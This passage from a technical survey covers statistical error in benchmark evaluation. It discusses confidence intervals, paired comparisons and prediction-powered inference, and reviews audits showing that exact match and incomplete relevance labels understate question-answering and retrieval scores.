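Keeping only the links that both methods suggest loses almost three quarters of the review links. The candidate check could not have shown this, because annotators never saw the links that neither method suggested. With so few links, each figure for the filtered retriever is uncertain by about .10 either way. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the links come from a few documents.

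Complete labelling is feasible here because the search space is one document. In a similar collection of natural reviews that Basch and colleagues used, the average review has 22 sentences and the average paper has 145, which makes about 3,200 sentence pairs. For a web-scale corpus, researchers would have to restrict the search to a small subset, and recall within that subset may differ from recall in the full corpus.

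### Comparing two systems

A sample large enough to estimate one system's score is often too small to compare two systems. If each score has an interval of ±.05, the difference between them has an interval of about ±.07, so a measured gap of .05 could be chance. With *m* and *h* as in the worked example, judges would need to read about 375 unmatched answers per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of .05.

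Automatic scores are noisy even when the labels have no errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

Comparing the systems question by question reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two mean scores on the same *n* questions as

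$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

The last term is the gain from pairing, which is positive whenever the two systems tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's example, with a correlation of .5 between the systems' scores, pairing cuts the variance by a third. A manual check can also use pairing. When two systems give the same answer, the verdict on it doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so judges can concentrate on the questions where the answers differ.

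Using one system's *h* for the others to save labour has the same flaw as correcting two scores with one coverage figure. It would again put System B from the earlier example below the less accurate System A. Reusing an *h* from an older system is particularly risky when the new one is of a different type.

Some teams manually check only their own system's answers. In the worked example, such a team would report a corrected .70 for its own system and an uncorrected .55 for a rival. If judges also accepted 40% of the rival's unmatched answers, the rival would score .73.

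Judges should also not know what result the team hopes for. Borderline answers are common, and a judge who helped build the system, or who knows that every answer in the batch is a supposed error, may lean one way without noticing. Hiding the system's name removes only part of this bias. Mixing in matched outputs and outputs that are almost certainly wrong also hides which answers are being checked, and it shows how lenient the judges are. Basch and colleagues added randomly chosen sentences to the suggestions, and annotators accepted only 6% of the random sentences on average. Blind judges still disagree with each other, and the standard errors above do not include that disagreement.

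### The queries are a sample too

The interval of plus or minus .05 describes the system's accuracy on the benchmark's questions, but people usually want to know how the system would do on other questions of the same kind. Miller therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population. For a benchmark of *N* questions, this adds a term to the standard error of the manual check.

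$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-m)^2\,h(1-h)}{n} + \frac{(1-h)^2\,m(1-m)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 questions, the extra term hardly changes the margin in the worked example, which stays at about plus or minus .05. With 200 questions, the 100 judgements cover every unmatched answer. If the judges are right, accuracy on those 200 questions is exactly .70, but the estimate for other questions of the same kind is .70 plus or minus .06. Only more questions can narrow that margin.

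Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while a formula that accounts for shared passages gave 1.34, three times as much. In MGSM, where the same mathematics problems appear in several languages, the ratio was 1.9.

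Retrieval checks have the same structure, because results for the same query tend to succeed or fail together. Marking the top ten results for ten queries produces 100 judgements, but these may carry little more information than ten independent observations. The TREC 2019 passage task is therefore a small sample, with 43 judged queries, even though assessors read many documents for each. If precision@10 varies between queries with a standard deviation of .30, the 95% confidence interval for a system's average over those 43 queries is plus or minus .09, even with every result judged. For a fixed number of judgements, it is usually better to cover more queries and judge fewer results for each.

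### Prediction-powered inference

The estimator so far uses the automatic score only to sort outputs into two groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a more general method, which combines a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. The predictions can be string matches, similarity scores or the verdicts of an LLM judge. Let *f* be the automatic score and *y* the human verdict. There are *N* outputs with only an automatic score and *n* randomly chosen outputs with both. The estimate is

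$$\hat{p}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

The first term is the average automatic score. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the *rectifier*, is the average error of the automatic score on the outputs that people judged. Subtracting it removes the bias, however large that is. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{p}_{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

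where σ² is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. The second term under the root is small when *N* is large, so the width depends mainly on how much the automatic score's error varies from output to output. A score that is always .20 too low is as useful as a perfect one, since the correction is the same everywhere.

Suppose a program scores 10,000 outputs, averaging .50, and people judge another 100 drawn at random from the same source. They find that 50 match a gold label and are correct, 20 are correct but don't match, and 30 are wrong. The program's score minus the human judgement (*f* − *y*) averages −.20 on these 100, so the estimate of true accuracy is .50 + .20 = .70. The interval is plus or minus .08, slightly narrower than the .09 from the 100 human judgements alone.

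That is still wider than the .05 from judging 100 unmatched outputs, because half of the judgements again go to matches. When the automatic score is a string match and matches are almost always right, judging only the unmatched outputs is a better use of judges' time. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the score is graded or comes from an LLM judge and no group of outputs can safely be left unread.

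The method makes no assumption about how good the predictions are, but it requires the judged and unjudged outputs to come from the same source. In its basic form, it also requires that the predictor was not trained on these outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who trace their estimator for averages to survey sampling, tested the method on scientific data sets with known answers. Treating the predictions as measurements gave intervals that missed the true value every time. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, the new method needed 189 human-labelled images, compared with 449 when using human labels alone. The reduction was smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 labels to 5,569.

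Poor automatic scores can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. Suppose a retriever's true precision is .60 but sparse benchmark labels put it at .05. The variance of the error is .2475, compared with .24 for the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the automatic scores in both terms by a number λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the automatic scores.

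With the best λ and a large *N*, the share of human judgements saved approximately equals the squared correlation between the automatic score and the human verdict. This share is 43% in the worked example but under 4% for the retriever with sparse labels. Automatic scores based on labels with very low coverage therefore save almost no human judgements.

Disagreement among judges limits the saving further. Chaganty and colleagues, whose estimator was an earlier version of the same idea, write the reduction in the number of judgements as

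$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the automatic metric and the average human judgement, and γ is the variance in judges' scores for the same output divided by the variance of the average judgement across outputs. On MS MARCO answers γ was .95, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of judgements needed. The metrics available in 2018 reduced it by 7% to 13% on summaries and answers.

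LLM judges correlate better with people than those metrics did, and researchers now apply the method to search. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) were the first to do so, in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* One limitation they note is that the method gives an interval for the average over all queries but not for a single query.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted prediction-powered inference to precision@k, which is calculated per query even though people label individual documents. A shorter follow-up, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), tested the method on a set of shopping queries. Adding an LLM judge's labels for 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error of precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50 points. About 18 more human-labelled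 queries would have achieved the same reduction. The LLM labels cost $946, most of which was unnecessary because 3,000 queries worked almost as well as 60,000.

Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgements to rank three versions of a working search system, and a live test with customers confirmed the order. The LLM judgements alone could not separate the three versions, because the scores were too high for all of them. The match with the live test is encouraging, but a random guess would put three systems in the right order one time in six.

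*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two systems by replacing each score in the formula with the difference between the systems' scores on the same input. The paper tests this on six machine-translation data sets with human scores for every output. Intervals based only on an LLM judge were very narrow, but contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human scores came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

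Using the same inputs for both systems nearly always helped. With different inputs for each system, the variance of the combined estimate was 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the data set.

With few human labels, however, the standard test can produce false positives more often than its nominal 5% rate, partly because it estimates λ and the variances from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test for such cases, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This test is less likely to detect a true difference, and it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

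## How far does exact match understate question-answering systems?

People accept many system answers to Natural Questions that the automatic score rejected. In three separate checks, human judgement raised measured accuracy by averages of 10, 14 and 24 points. The size of the gap depends on the systems, the matching rule, how strictly people judge, and which of two faults a check can find.

Exact match can reject a correct answer because of a *wording mismatch*, where the gold list contains the answer but the system phrased it differently, as with "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". It can also do so because of a *missing answer*, where the list lacks a valid answer altogether. Google Research's *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, the announcement of a 2020 competition, gives the example of a question about what type of car a Jeep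 is. "Off-road vehicles" and "crossover SUVs" are both valid, so a list with only one of them is incomplete. A better matching program can fix a wording mismatch but not a missing answer. Only missing answers are failures of label recall in the strict sense.

An early answer key distinguished different forms of one answer from different answers. Breck, Burger and colleagues describe it in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*. The key covered 198 questions from TREC's 1999 question-answering evaluation, and it used semicolons to separate forms of one answer and vertical bars to separate different answers. For the company that created the Mosaic browser, it listed "National Center for Supercomputing Applications" and "NCSA" as two forms of one answer, and "Netscape Communications" as another answer. Later studies often report a single gap that combines missing forms with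 missing answers.

### A recheck of 301 questions

In the best-known check, Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 in the Natural Questions-Open test set, and got 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a gold answer. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, and a third person settled the disagreements. The team then added the accepted answers to the gold list and rescored every system, so scores could only rise.

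The table shows four of the 12 systems. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered from memory, while the other two searched Wikipedia.

| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Rise in points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 | .18 |
| InstructGPT, with 64 example answers | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 | .45 |
| EMDR², retriever and reader trained together | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 | .73 |
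| DPR, with a reader that copies text from a passage | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 | .78 |

Scores rose by 24 points on average across all 12 systems, but by only 18 across the ten that searched Wikipedia, so the two versions of InstructGPT account for some of the average rise. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to reply in long statements, which almost never equal a gold answer. The 64 examples showed it the expected format and raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy by only four, so most of the apparent improvement was a change of style.

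Exact match also ranked the systems differently than people did. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). It is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The two rankings agreed on 39 of the 66 pairs and disagreed on 24, and three pairs were tied, so tau was .23. But 17 of the 24 disagreements involved InstructGPT, and tau is about .65 among the ten other systems. Exact match ranked systems that write short answers in a similar style passably well, but it did poorly when the comparison included a chattier model.

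The sample is too small to say which system was best. Kamalloo and colleagues report that InstructGPT with examples set a new record for the benchmark, but it led the next two systems by only 2.7 points, or eight questions. With 301 questions, each of the top scores has a 95% interval of about five points either way. Exact-match rankings also varied with the sample. R2-D2, another of the systems, beat EMDR² by 0.9 points on the full test set but lost to it by 0.4 on the sample. Each system's gain over its exact-match score is much more certain, because it compares two ways of scoring the same answers. EMDR² gained about 60 questions out of 301.

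### What exact match missed

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Question with a list of possible answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
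| Ambiguous question or wrong gold label | 14% | Two air dates for "the next episode" of a television series |

They also had a category for numbers that are equal or nearly so, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees".

Half of the failures are therefore clear wording mismatches. List and ambiguous questions are mostly cases of missing answers, and together with the wrong gold labels they make up about a third of the failures. Answers that differ in detail may be right or wrong. "July 4, 1960" restates "1960" more precisely, but "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are different answers to where a football game takes place. The categories are rough, because the list group also includes a few reworded answers, such as "between 1881 and 1885" for "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885". The shares also count each distinct answer once, however many systems gave it, so they do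 not convert directly into points of accuracy.

The team found a similar split when it asked InstructGPT to grade the answers, showing it the question and the gold answer each time. InstructGPT accepted 70% of the 493 missed answers and rejected 149. GPT-4 rejected 137. Both graders accepted most of the answers that exact match had missed because of wording, but they still rejected many valid answers to list questions, and they did about as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong gold labels. So graders that relied on the gold list still rejected around 30% of the missed answers, even though they had some knowledge of their own.

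### Matching patterns instead of strings

Another way to catch different wordings is to write the gold answer as a *regular expression*, a pattern that can match many strings. The pattern `Bhimrao.*Ambedkar|B\. R\. Ambedkar` accepts "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ambedkar", with or without the middle name. CuratedTREC, a set of questions from TREC evaluations of the early 2000s, has gold answers of this kind.

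Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their check on 444 questions from a 2002 evaluation, using seven modern systems that gave 1,872 distinct answers. Pattern matching still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, but it ranked the five systems other than InstructGPT in the same order as human judges did. The best system from the original evaluation scored 88.1%, ahead of every modern system under pattern matching. Human judges put the two versions of InstructGPT ahead of it by 1.9 and 2.9 points, although leads that small are within the noise for 444 questions. The 9.9 points are not directly comparable with the 24 on Natural Questions, because the questions and the set of systems differ.

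Looser matching can easily overstate accuracy. Breck and colleagues' program Qaviar reduced words to their stems and accepted a response if it contained enough of the important words in the answer key. They tested it on 37,927 responses that NIST's assessors had already judged. With the threshold at a quarter of the key's words, Qaviar rejected 6.4% of the correct responses and accepted 6.6% of the incorrect ones. Because only 15% of the responses were correct, it wrongly accepted 2,125 and wrongly rejected 372, which would put overall accuracy at 20%. By the crossover formula, these error rates would overstate the score of any system whose true accuracy is below about 51%.

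Breck and colleagues also listed reasons why word matching fails, most of which reappear in the later studies. Numbers can be written in different ways, places and dates can be given at different levels of detail, and a question such as "Where is Rochester?" has more than 20 possible answers in the United States alone. Unlike most gold lists, their key already contained many of the answers that the TREC systems gave, because the annotator had consulted those systems' responses while writing it.

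### How strictly people judge

Google Research announced the EfficientQA competition, which asked teams to build question-answering systems within strict memory limits. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers rated eight of the best entries by hand. The test questions were collected in the same way as Natural Questions and had up to five reference answers each. Three raters marked every answer as definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect, and the organisers used the rating that at least two of them gave.

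| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

Across the eight systems, accuracy rose by 10 points on average under the strict definition and by 21 under the loose one. Researchers often quote the strict result as a rise of about 23%, which is relative to the exact-match score, not 23 points.

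Ambiguous questions explain most of the gap between the two definitions. FB Hybrid's scores under the two definitions differ by 12.5 points across all questions, but by only three points on the 51.5% that the organisers classed as unambiguous. For example, someone who asks who has the most Super Bowl rings might mean a player, a coach or a team. The raters agreed that this question was ambiguous but split three ways on whether "Pittsburgh Steelers" was a correct answer.

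Min and colleagues also examined 50 questions for which raters had called an unmatched answer definitely correct. In 60% of them, an answer meant the same as the gold answer. In 20%, the question referred to more than one person or event, and in 14%, the level of detail differed. Another 6% were open-ended, and 2% had wrong gold labels. A question could fall into several groups. With only 50 questions, the 60% is consistent with the 50% that Kamalloo and colleagues found.

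UCLNLP-FB gained the least of the four systems in the table. NAVER RDR gained much more, enough to overtake it and win the track for systems under 500 MiB. UCLNLP-FB answered each question by finding the most similar one in a stored collection of question-answer pairs, which included Natural Questions. This probably made its answers closer to the annotators' wording, so exact match missed fewer of its correct answers.

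Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, judged five systems on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. For the four systems based on large language models, the automatic rule accepted any response that contained a gold answer. Their accuracy under human judgement was still 10 to 17 points higher on Natural Questions and seven to eight points higher on TriviaQA. TriviaQA's longer lists of gold answers may explain its smaller gap. Only one of the ten pairs of systems swapped places in the rankings on Natural Questions, and none did on TriviaQA.

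Wang and colleagues' check probably missed many valid answers that were not on the gold list. They removed questions whose answers change over time, and they judged responses against the gold answers, even when these contained factual errors. For a question about where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". The annotators marked "the East Side of town" as incorrect, although they accepted another response that also places the greasers there. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators did not know which answers were gold and judged each answer on its own merits. Both studies tested a system with a Fusion-in-Decoder reader, though the versions and the questions differed. Its score rose by 17 points in Kamalloo and colleagues' check and by 10 in Wang and colleagues'. One would expect a difference in this direction if Wang and colleagues' check found mainly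 wording mismatches and Kamalloo and colleagues' also found valid answers missing from the gold list.

### Questions in a conversation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers hold 1,446 conversations with four systems, covering 100 passages. The workers asked questions without seeing the passage, then checked the answers against it. Two more people validated each answer. A simple system based on the language model BERT got 82.6% of its answers right by this count, but its automatic score on QuAC, the standard benchmark for conversational question answering, was 63.2.

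The 19-point gap between these figures does not measure the effect of missing labels, because the automatic score is token F1 and the human figure is the share of right answers. The questions also differ, since the benchmark replays a fixed conversation between two people, whereas the crowdworkers responded to the system's own replies and asked more open-ended and unanswerable questions. Li and colleagues nonetheless attribute the higher human figures to gold answers that do not cover every correct reply.

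Another system, GraphFlow, beat BERT on F1 (64.9 to 63.2) but trailed it in the human check (81.0% to 82.6%). On questions that the passage could answer, however, GraphFlow was ahead by both measures. The reversal therefore seems to come from how the systems handled unanswerable questions rather than from missing gold answers.

### Questions with several answers

AmbigQA is a version of Natural Questions whose annotators tried to list every valid answer, 2.2 per question on average. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (Shao and Huang, 2021) tests a system that first collects possible answers and then verifies each one. On the development set, 2,046 of the system's answers matched a listed answer and 1,323 did not. Shao and Huang examined 25 of the unmatched answers, chosen at random. Thirteen were listed answers worded differently, seven were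 valid answers that the annotators had not listed, and five were wrong.

So 20 of the 25 answers marked wrong were acceptable. If the same proportion held for all 1,323, the share of the system's answers that were correct would rise from 61% to about 92%, give or take six points. The real figure may be lower, because some of the reworded answers could repeat ones the system had already given, and the researchers were judging their own system. Seven of the 20 acceptable answers, again about a third, were missing from the list even though the annotators had tried to make it complete.

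The scoring rule in *A²Search* (2025) counts each reference answer only once, so a system that may give several answers cannot collect extra exact matches by listing paraphrases. If it gives two synonyms for one reference answer, it scores one hit and a precision of 50%.

Gold lists for such questions can also contain wrong answers. QUEST is a benchmark of questions that ask for sets of things, such as "Action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China". A program generated the questions and answers from the names of Wikipedia categories, and people then vetted them. LOFT, a later benchmark suite, includes a version of QUEST with only 100 test questions and 328 candidate answers. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, revised these gold answers by hand. For each question they pooled the original gold answers with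 everything their own systems proposed, and checked each candidate against Wikipedia and sources such as the film database IMDB. They sorted the candidates into clear matches, clear mismatches and debatable cases, and left the debatable ones out of the scoring.

In the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored .28 when it read the whole collection and .35 when it read only retrieved documents. With the revised answers, Scales and colleagues got .50 and .55 for the same two methods. They conclude that a third or more of the original errors were due to incorrect or debatable gold answers. Failures fell by about 31% in both cases, but part of that drop may be because the team also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page.

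Missing answers cannot explain this improvement. The score gives credit only when a system's list includes every gold answer, and it ignores extra answers, so adding missing answers to the gold list can only lower the score. The gain must come from gold answers that the team removed, apart from any effect of merging the passages. One question asked for speculative fiction of the 2010s about Washington state, and its gold answer was the novel *Seveneves*. The team judged the novel a clear mismatch, which left the question with no right answer. Precision would show the effect of missing answers, but Scales and colleagues report it only for the revised list.

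The revised list is also incomplete, because it draws only on candidates that the original annotators or the tested systems proposed. The test has only 100 questions, so a score of .55 has a margin of error of about .10.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected answer key for questions about long documents. Its reviewers checked questions that one system had answered confidently but got no points for. Mistakes in the key are common among such questions, so this is an efficient way to find them, but it gives no estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark. In roughly 95 cases, mostly counting or listing questions, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong and left the answer unchanged.

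### Grading long answers

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes how researchers moved from exact match towards LLM judges, which compare a response with a reference answer, because language models give long replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, with widely copied instructions for the judge. The judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the important information in the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. The instructions allow for misspelled names and for numbers that are right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 120k, for example, 124k is correct and 113k is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

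*SealQA* (2025) reuses these instructions for questions that require a web search, and *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) also keeps the three grades but changes the instructions to handle longer responses. Its researchers had the original judge grade each response ten times at a high randomness setting, then used patterns in the responses whose grade kept changing to improve the instructions.

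These rules fix wording mismatches but don't add missing answers. The judge in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another test of search systems, accepts abbreviations and aliases, but its instructions forbid it to argue for any answer other than the listed one. A judge that followed them would have to reject "Jicheng" on the Beijing question. This approach is reasonable if each question has exactly one answer, so benchmark builders try to make sure of that beforehand. *ECUAS_n* (2026), for example, removed ambiguous and time-dependent questions from a sample of TriviaQA, leaving 455.

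A small audit suggests how much labelling error remains when an LLM judge accounts for differences in wording. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers looked up the answers to 100 TriviaQA questions. Three had a wrong reference answer, and five had an incomplete one, so other acceptable answers would not get credit. Apart from the incomplete cases, the researcher agreed with the LLM judge every time. The 5% share of incomplete answers is a rough figure, and it is probably higher on Natural Questions, which has shorter answer lists.

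The errors that LLM judges still make may also lower scores. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared six judges with human verdicts on 200 answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and every error was the rejection of an answer that people had accepted. *ListQA* (2026), which grades each item in a list separately, had people mark 3,313 items, and they agreed with the judge on 92.8%. The judge's scores were slightly lower than theirs for all three models tested. Judges can be too lenient in other settings.

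*ReSeek* (2025) still uses exact match as the main metric for search agents on seven question sets, including Natural Questions. Exact match can work well when a task tightly constrains the form of the answer. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of property questions, exact match and an LLM judge differed by no more than about 0.3 points for four models. Some of these differences were the judge's mistakes, such as rejecting a correct list because its items were in a different order.

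Exact match is riskier when researchers change a model and want to know whether its knowledge has changed. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test whether an intervention makes a model more or less factual. Telling the model to answer briefly helps, but an intervention that also affected the wording of its answers could change the score without changing its knowledge, much as 64 examples of the expected format did for InstructGPT.

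## How many relevant passages do retrieval benchmarks leave unlabelled?

On many benchmarks, most of the passages a retriever returns have no label. How much this lowers measured precision depends on the share of results without a positive label (1 − *m* in the manual check) and the share of those that are relevant (*h*). Both are large on MS MARCO, where an editor marked only one passage as relevant for most queries.

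### The MS MARCO audit

A widely quoted figure for MS MARCO comes from *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020), a paper about training a retriever. Training uses positive examples, which answer the question, and negative examples, which do not. Researchers often use unlabelled passages that an existing retriever ranks near the top as negatives, because these are the hardest to tell from real answers. *RocketQA* reports a manual check of such passages for 100 questions, which found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. For example, the second-ranked passage for a question about how many kilohertz there are in a megahertz has no label, although it explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and works out that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz.

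The 70% figure is rough. The researchers, who worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, read the passages themselves, and their paper doesn't give the number of passages, the judges' background or how often they agreed. If the 100 questions were a random sample, sampling error alone would be at most about nine points either way. "Highly relevant" is also a looser standard than answering the question. A high figure supported the researchers' case for their training method.

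The finished retriever had an MRR@10 of .37 on the benchmark, so a labelled passage came first for at most 37% of the development queries. If 70% of the unlabelled first results were relevant, the first result would be relevant for roughly 80% of queries.

The training experiments support the audit indirectly. When the team used top-ranked unlabelled passages as negatives, MRR@10 fell from .333 to .260. When it kept only those that a slower, more accurate model confidently rejected, MRR@10 rose to .364. One would expect this pattern if many of the supposed negatives were actually relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues noticed that the top passages from their own ranker often looked as good as or better than the labelled ones.

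The 70% applies only to the very top of a good retriever's list. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to relabel the negatives in several training sets. More than half of the MS MARCO training queries had at least one false negative, compared with about 3% in SciDocsRR, a set of scientific documents. But each MS MARCO query came with about 25 negatives, and most of the affected queries had only one or two false ones. The share of unlabelled passages that are relevant therefore falls quickly further down the ranking.

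### Relabelling TREC-COVID

Pooled collections have far more labels than MS MARCO, but they can still miss relevant documents. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets from different fields. One of them, TREC-COVID, has 50 queries about the pandemic, 171,332 scientific papers and an average of 494 relevant papers per query. Many research teams contributed results to its pool, so one might expect few gaps in its labels.

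The team first measured hole rates, the share of each system's top-ten results that were unjudged. The rate was 6.4% for BM25, the standard keyword method, which ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers turn the query and each document into a vector (a list of numbers) and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Their rates were much higher, at 14.4% for ANCE and 31.8% for TAS-B.

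Thakur and colleagues then judged 980 of the unlabelled query-document pairs themselves. They followed the original guidelines and did not know which system had returned each document. The table shows seven of the nine systems they rescored.

| System | Search method | Hole@10 | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords | 6.4% | .656 | .668 |
| docT5query | Keywords, with likely queries added to each document | 2.8% | .713 | .714 |
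| BM25 with a reranker | Keywords, then a model that reorders the top 100 | 1.6% | .757 | .760 |
| ColBERT | One vector per word | 12.4% | .677 | .735 |
| ANCE | One vector per document | 14.4% | .654 | .735 |
| TAS-B | One vector per document | 31.8% | .481 | .555 |
| DPR | One vector per document | 30.6% | .332 | .445 |

The three systems that start from keywords gained .012 or less, and the four that use vectors gained between .058 and .113. ANCE went from .002 behind BM25 to .067 ahead of it.

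Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pool was built, which favoured keyword search even though many teams took part. It is hard for a keyword system to find a paper that discusses the topic in different words from the query, so assessors may never have seen such papers. The reranker has the lowest hole rate because it can only reorder documents that BM25 has already found.

Some other BEIR datasets have an even clearer bias. Seven of the eight search techniques used to collect tweets for Signal-1M relied on matching words. The candidates for BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, also came from word matching.

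Keyword bias doesn't explain every unjudged result. DeepCT also searches by keywords, using word weights learned by a neural network, but 19.4% of its top results were unjudged. It was one of the weakest systems, and a weak system may return odd documents that no other system ranked highly.

A high hole rate also doesn't always mean a large loss in score. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) points out that an unjudged document can change a score only if it is relevant. TAS-B had more than twice ANCE's hole rate but gained slightly less from the new labels. On this dataset, TAS-B tended to return very short documents, with a median length of 10 words compared with 160 for ANCE, and many of them probably contained too little to be relevant.

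### Relabelling seven datasets with debating models

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to many more queries, using language models for most of the reading. They relabelled 3,657 queries from seven datasets. Two were the BEIR versions of MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and the other five came from RobustQA, a benchmark with questions from StackExchange forums. They called their four-step labelling method DREAM and the resulting benchmark BRIDGE.

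1. The team ran 25 retrieval systems and pooled their top ten results for every query, which gave 296,053 candidate passages.
2. Three language models compared each candidate with the query and its known answers. The team dropped a passage only if all three found it irrelevant, which left 116,622.
3. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 debated each remaining passage. One began from the position that the passage was relevant and the other from the position that it was not. Each copy criticised the other's argument, picked out evidence and gave a verdict. If the verdicts differed, they debated for a second round.
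4. If they still disagreed, three crowdworkers read the passage along with the arguments from the debate, and the majority decided.

The two copies disagreed on 4,056 passages (3.5%), which people then settled for about $506. The process found 29,824 relevant passages that had no label, against 6,976 labelled in the original benchmarks. The average query went from about two labelled passages to about ten. By this count, the label recall of the original benchmarks was 19%.

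The count is probably somewhat too high. Ban and colleagues had specialists label 700 passages and compared DREAM's labels with theirs, leaving out the cases that went to crowdworkers. DREAM accepted 98% of the relevant passages and rejected 92% of the irrelevant ones. The two rates average 95.2%, slightly better than the 93.8% for crowdworkers working alone. A single language model without a debate rejected only half of the irrelevant passages.

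But most of the 116,622 candidates were irrelevant, so wrongly accepting 8% of the irrelevant ones would produce roughly 7,000 mistaken labels. That would leave about 23,000 unlabelled relevant passages instead of 29,824, and the original labels would still cover less than a quarter of all relevant passages.

Other features of the method make the count too low. A passage counted as relevant only if it supported an answer on the benchmark's list, so passages that supported valid but unlisted answers stayed unlabelled. The pool also stopped at rank ten.

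The next table gives averages over the 25 systems. Hit@10 is the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten.

| Dataset | Passages in corpus | Relevant passages per query, new labels | Newly found share of top ten | Hit@10, old to new labels | nDCG@10, old to new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 16.8 | 36.2% | .51 to .82 | .30 to .38 |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 7.0 | 16.3% | .61 to .75 | .41 to .40 |
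| Science | 1.0 million | 16.1 | 20.6% | .46 to .71 | .28 to .23 |
| Technology | 639,000 | 10.9 | 14.1% | .39 to .58 | .21 to .20 |
| Writing | 200,000 | 8.5 | 13.2% | .67 to .79 | .45 to .38 |
| Recreation | 167,000 | 4.6 | 7.9% | .63 to .70 | .44 to .38 |
| Lifestyle | 119,000 | 6.6 | 11.4% | .66 to .76 | .45 to .39 |

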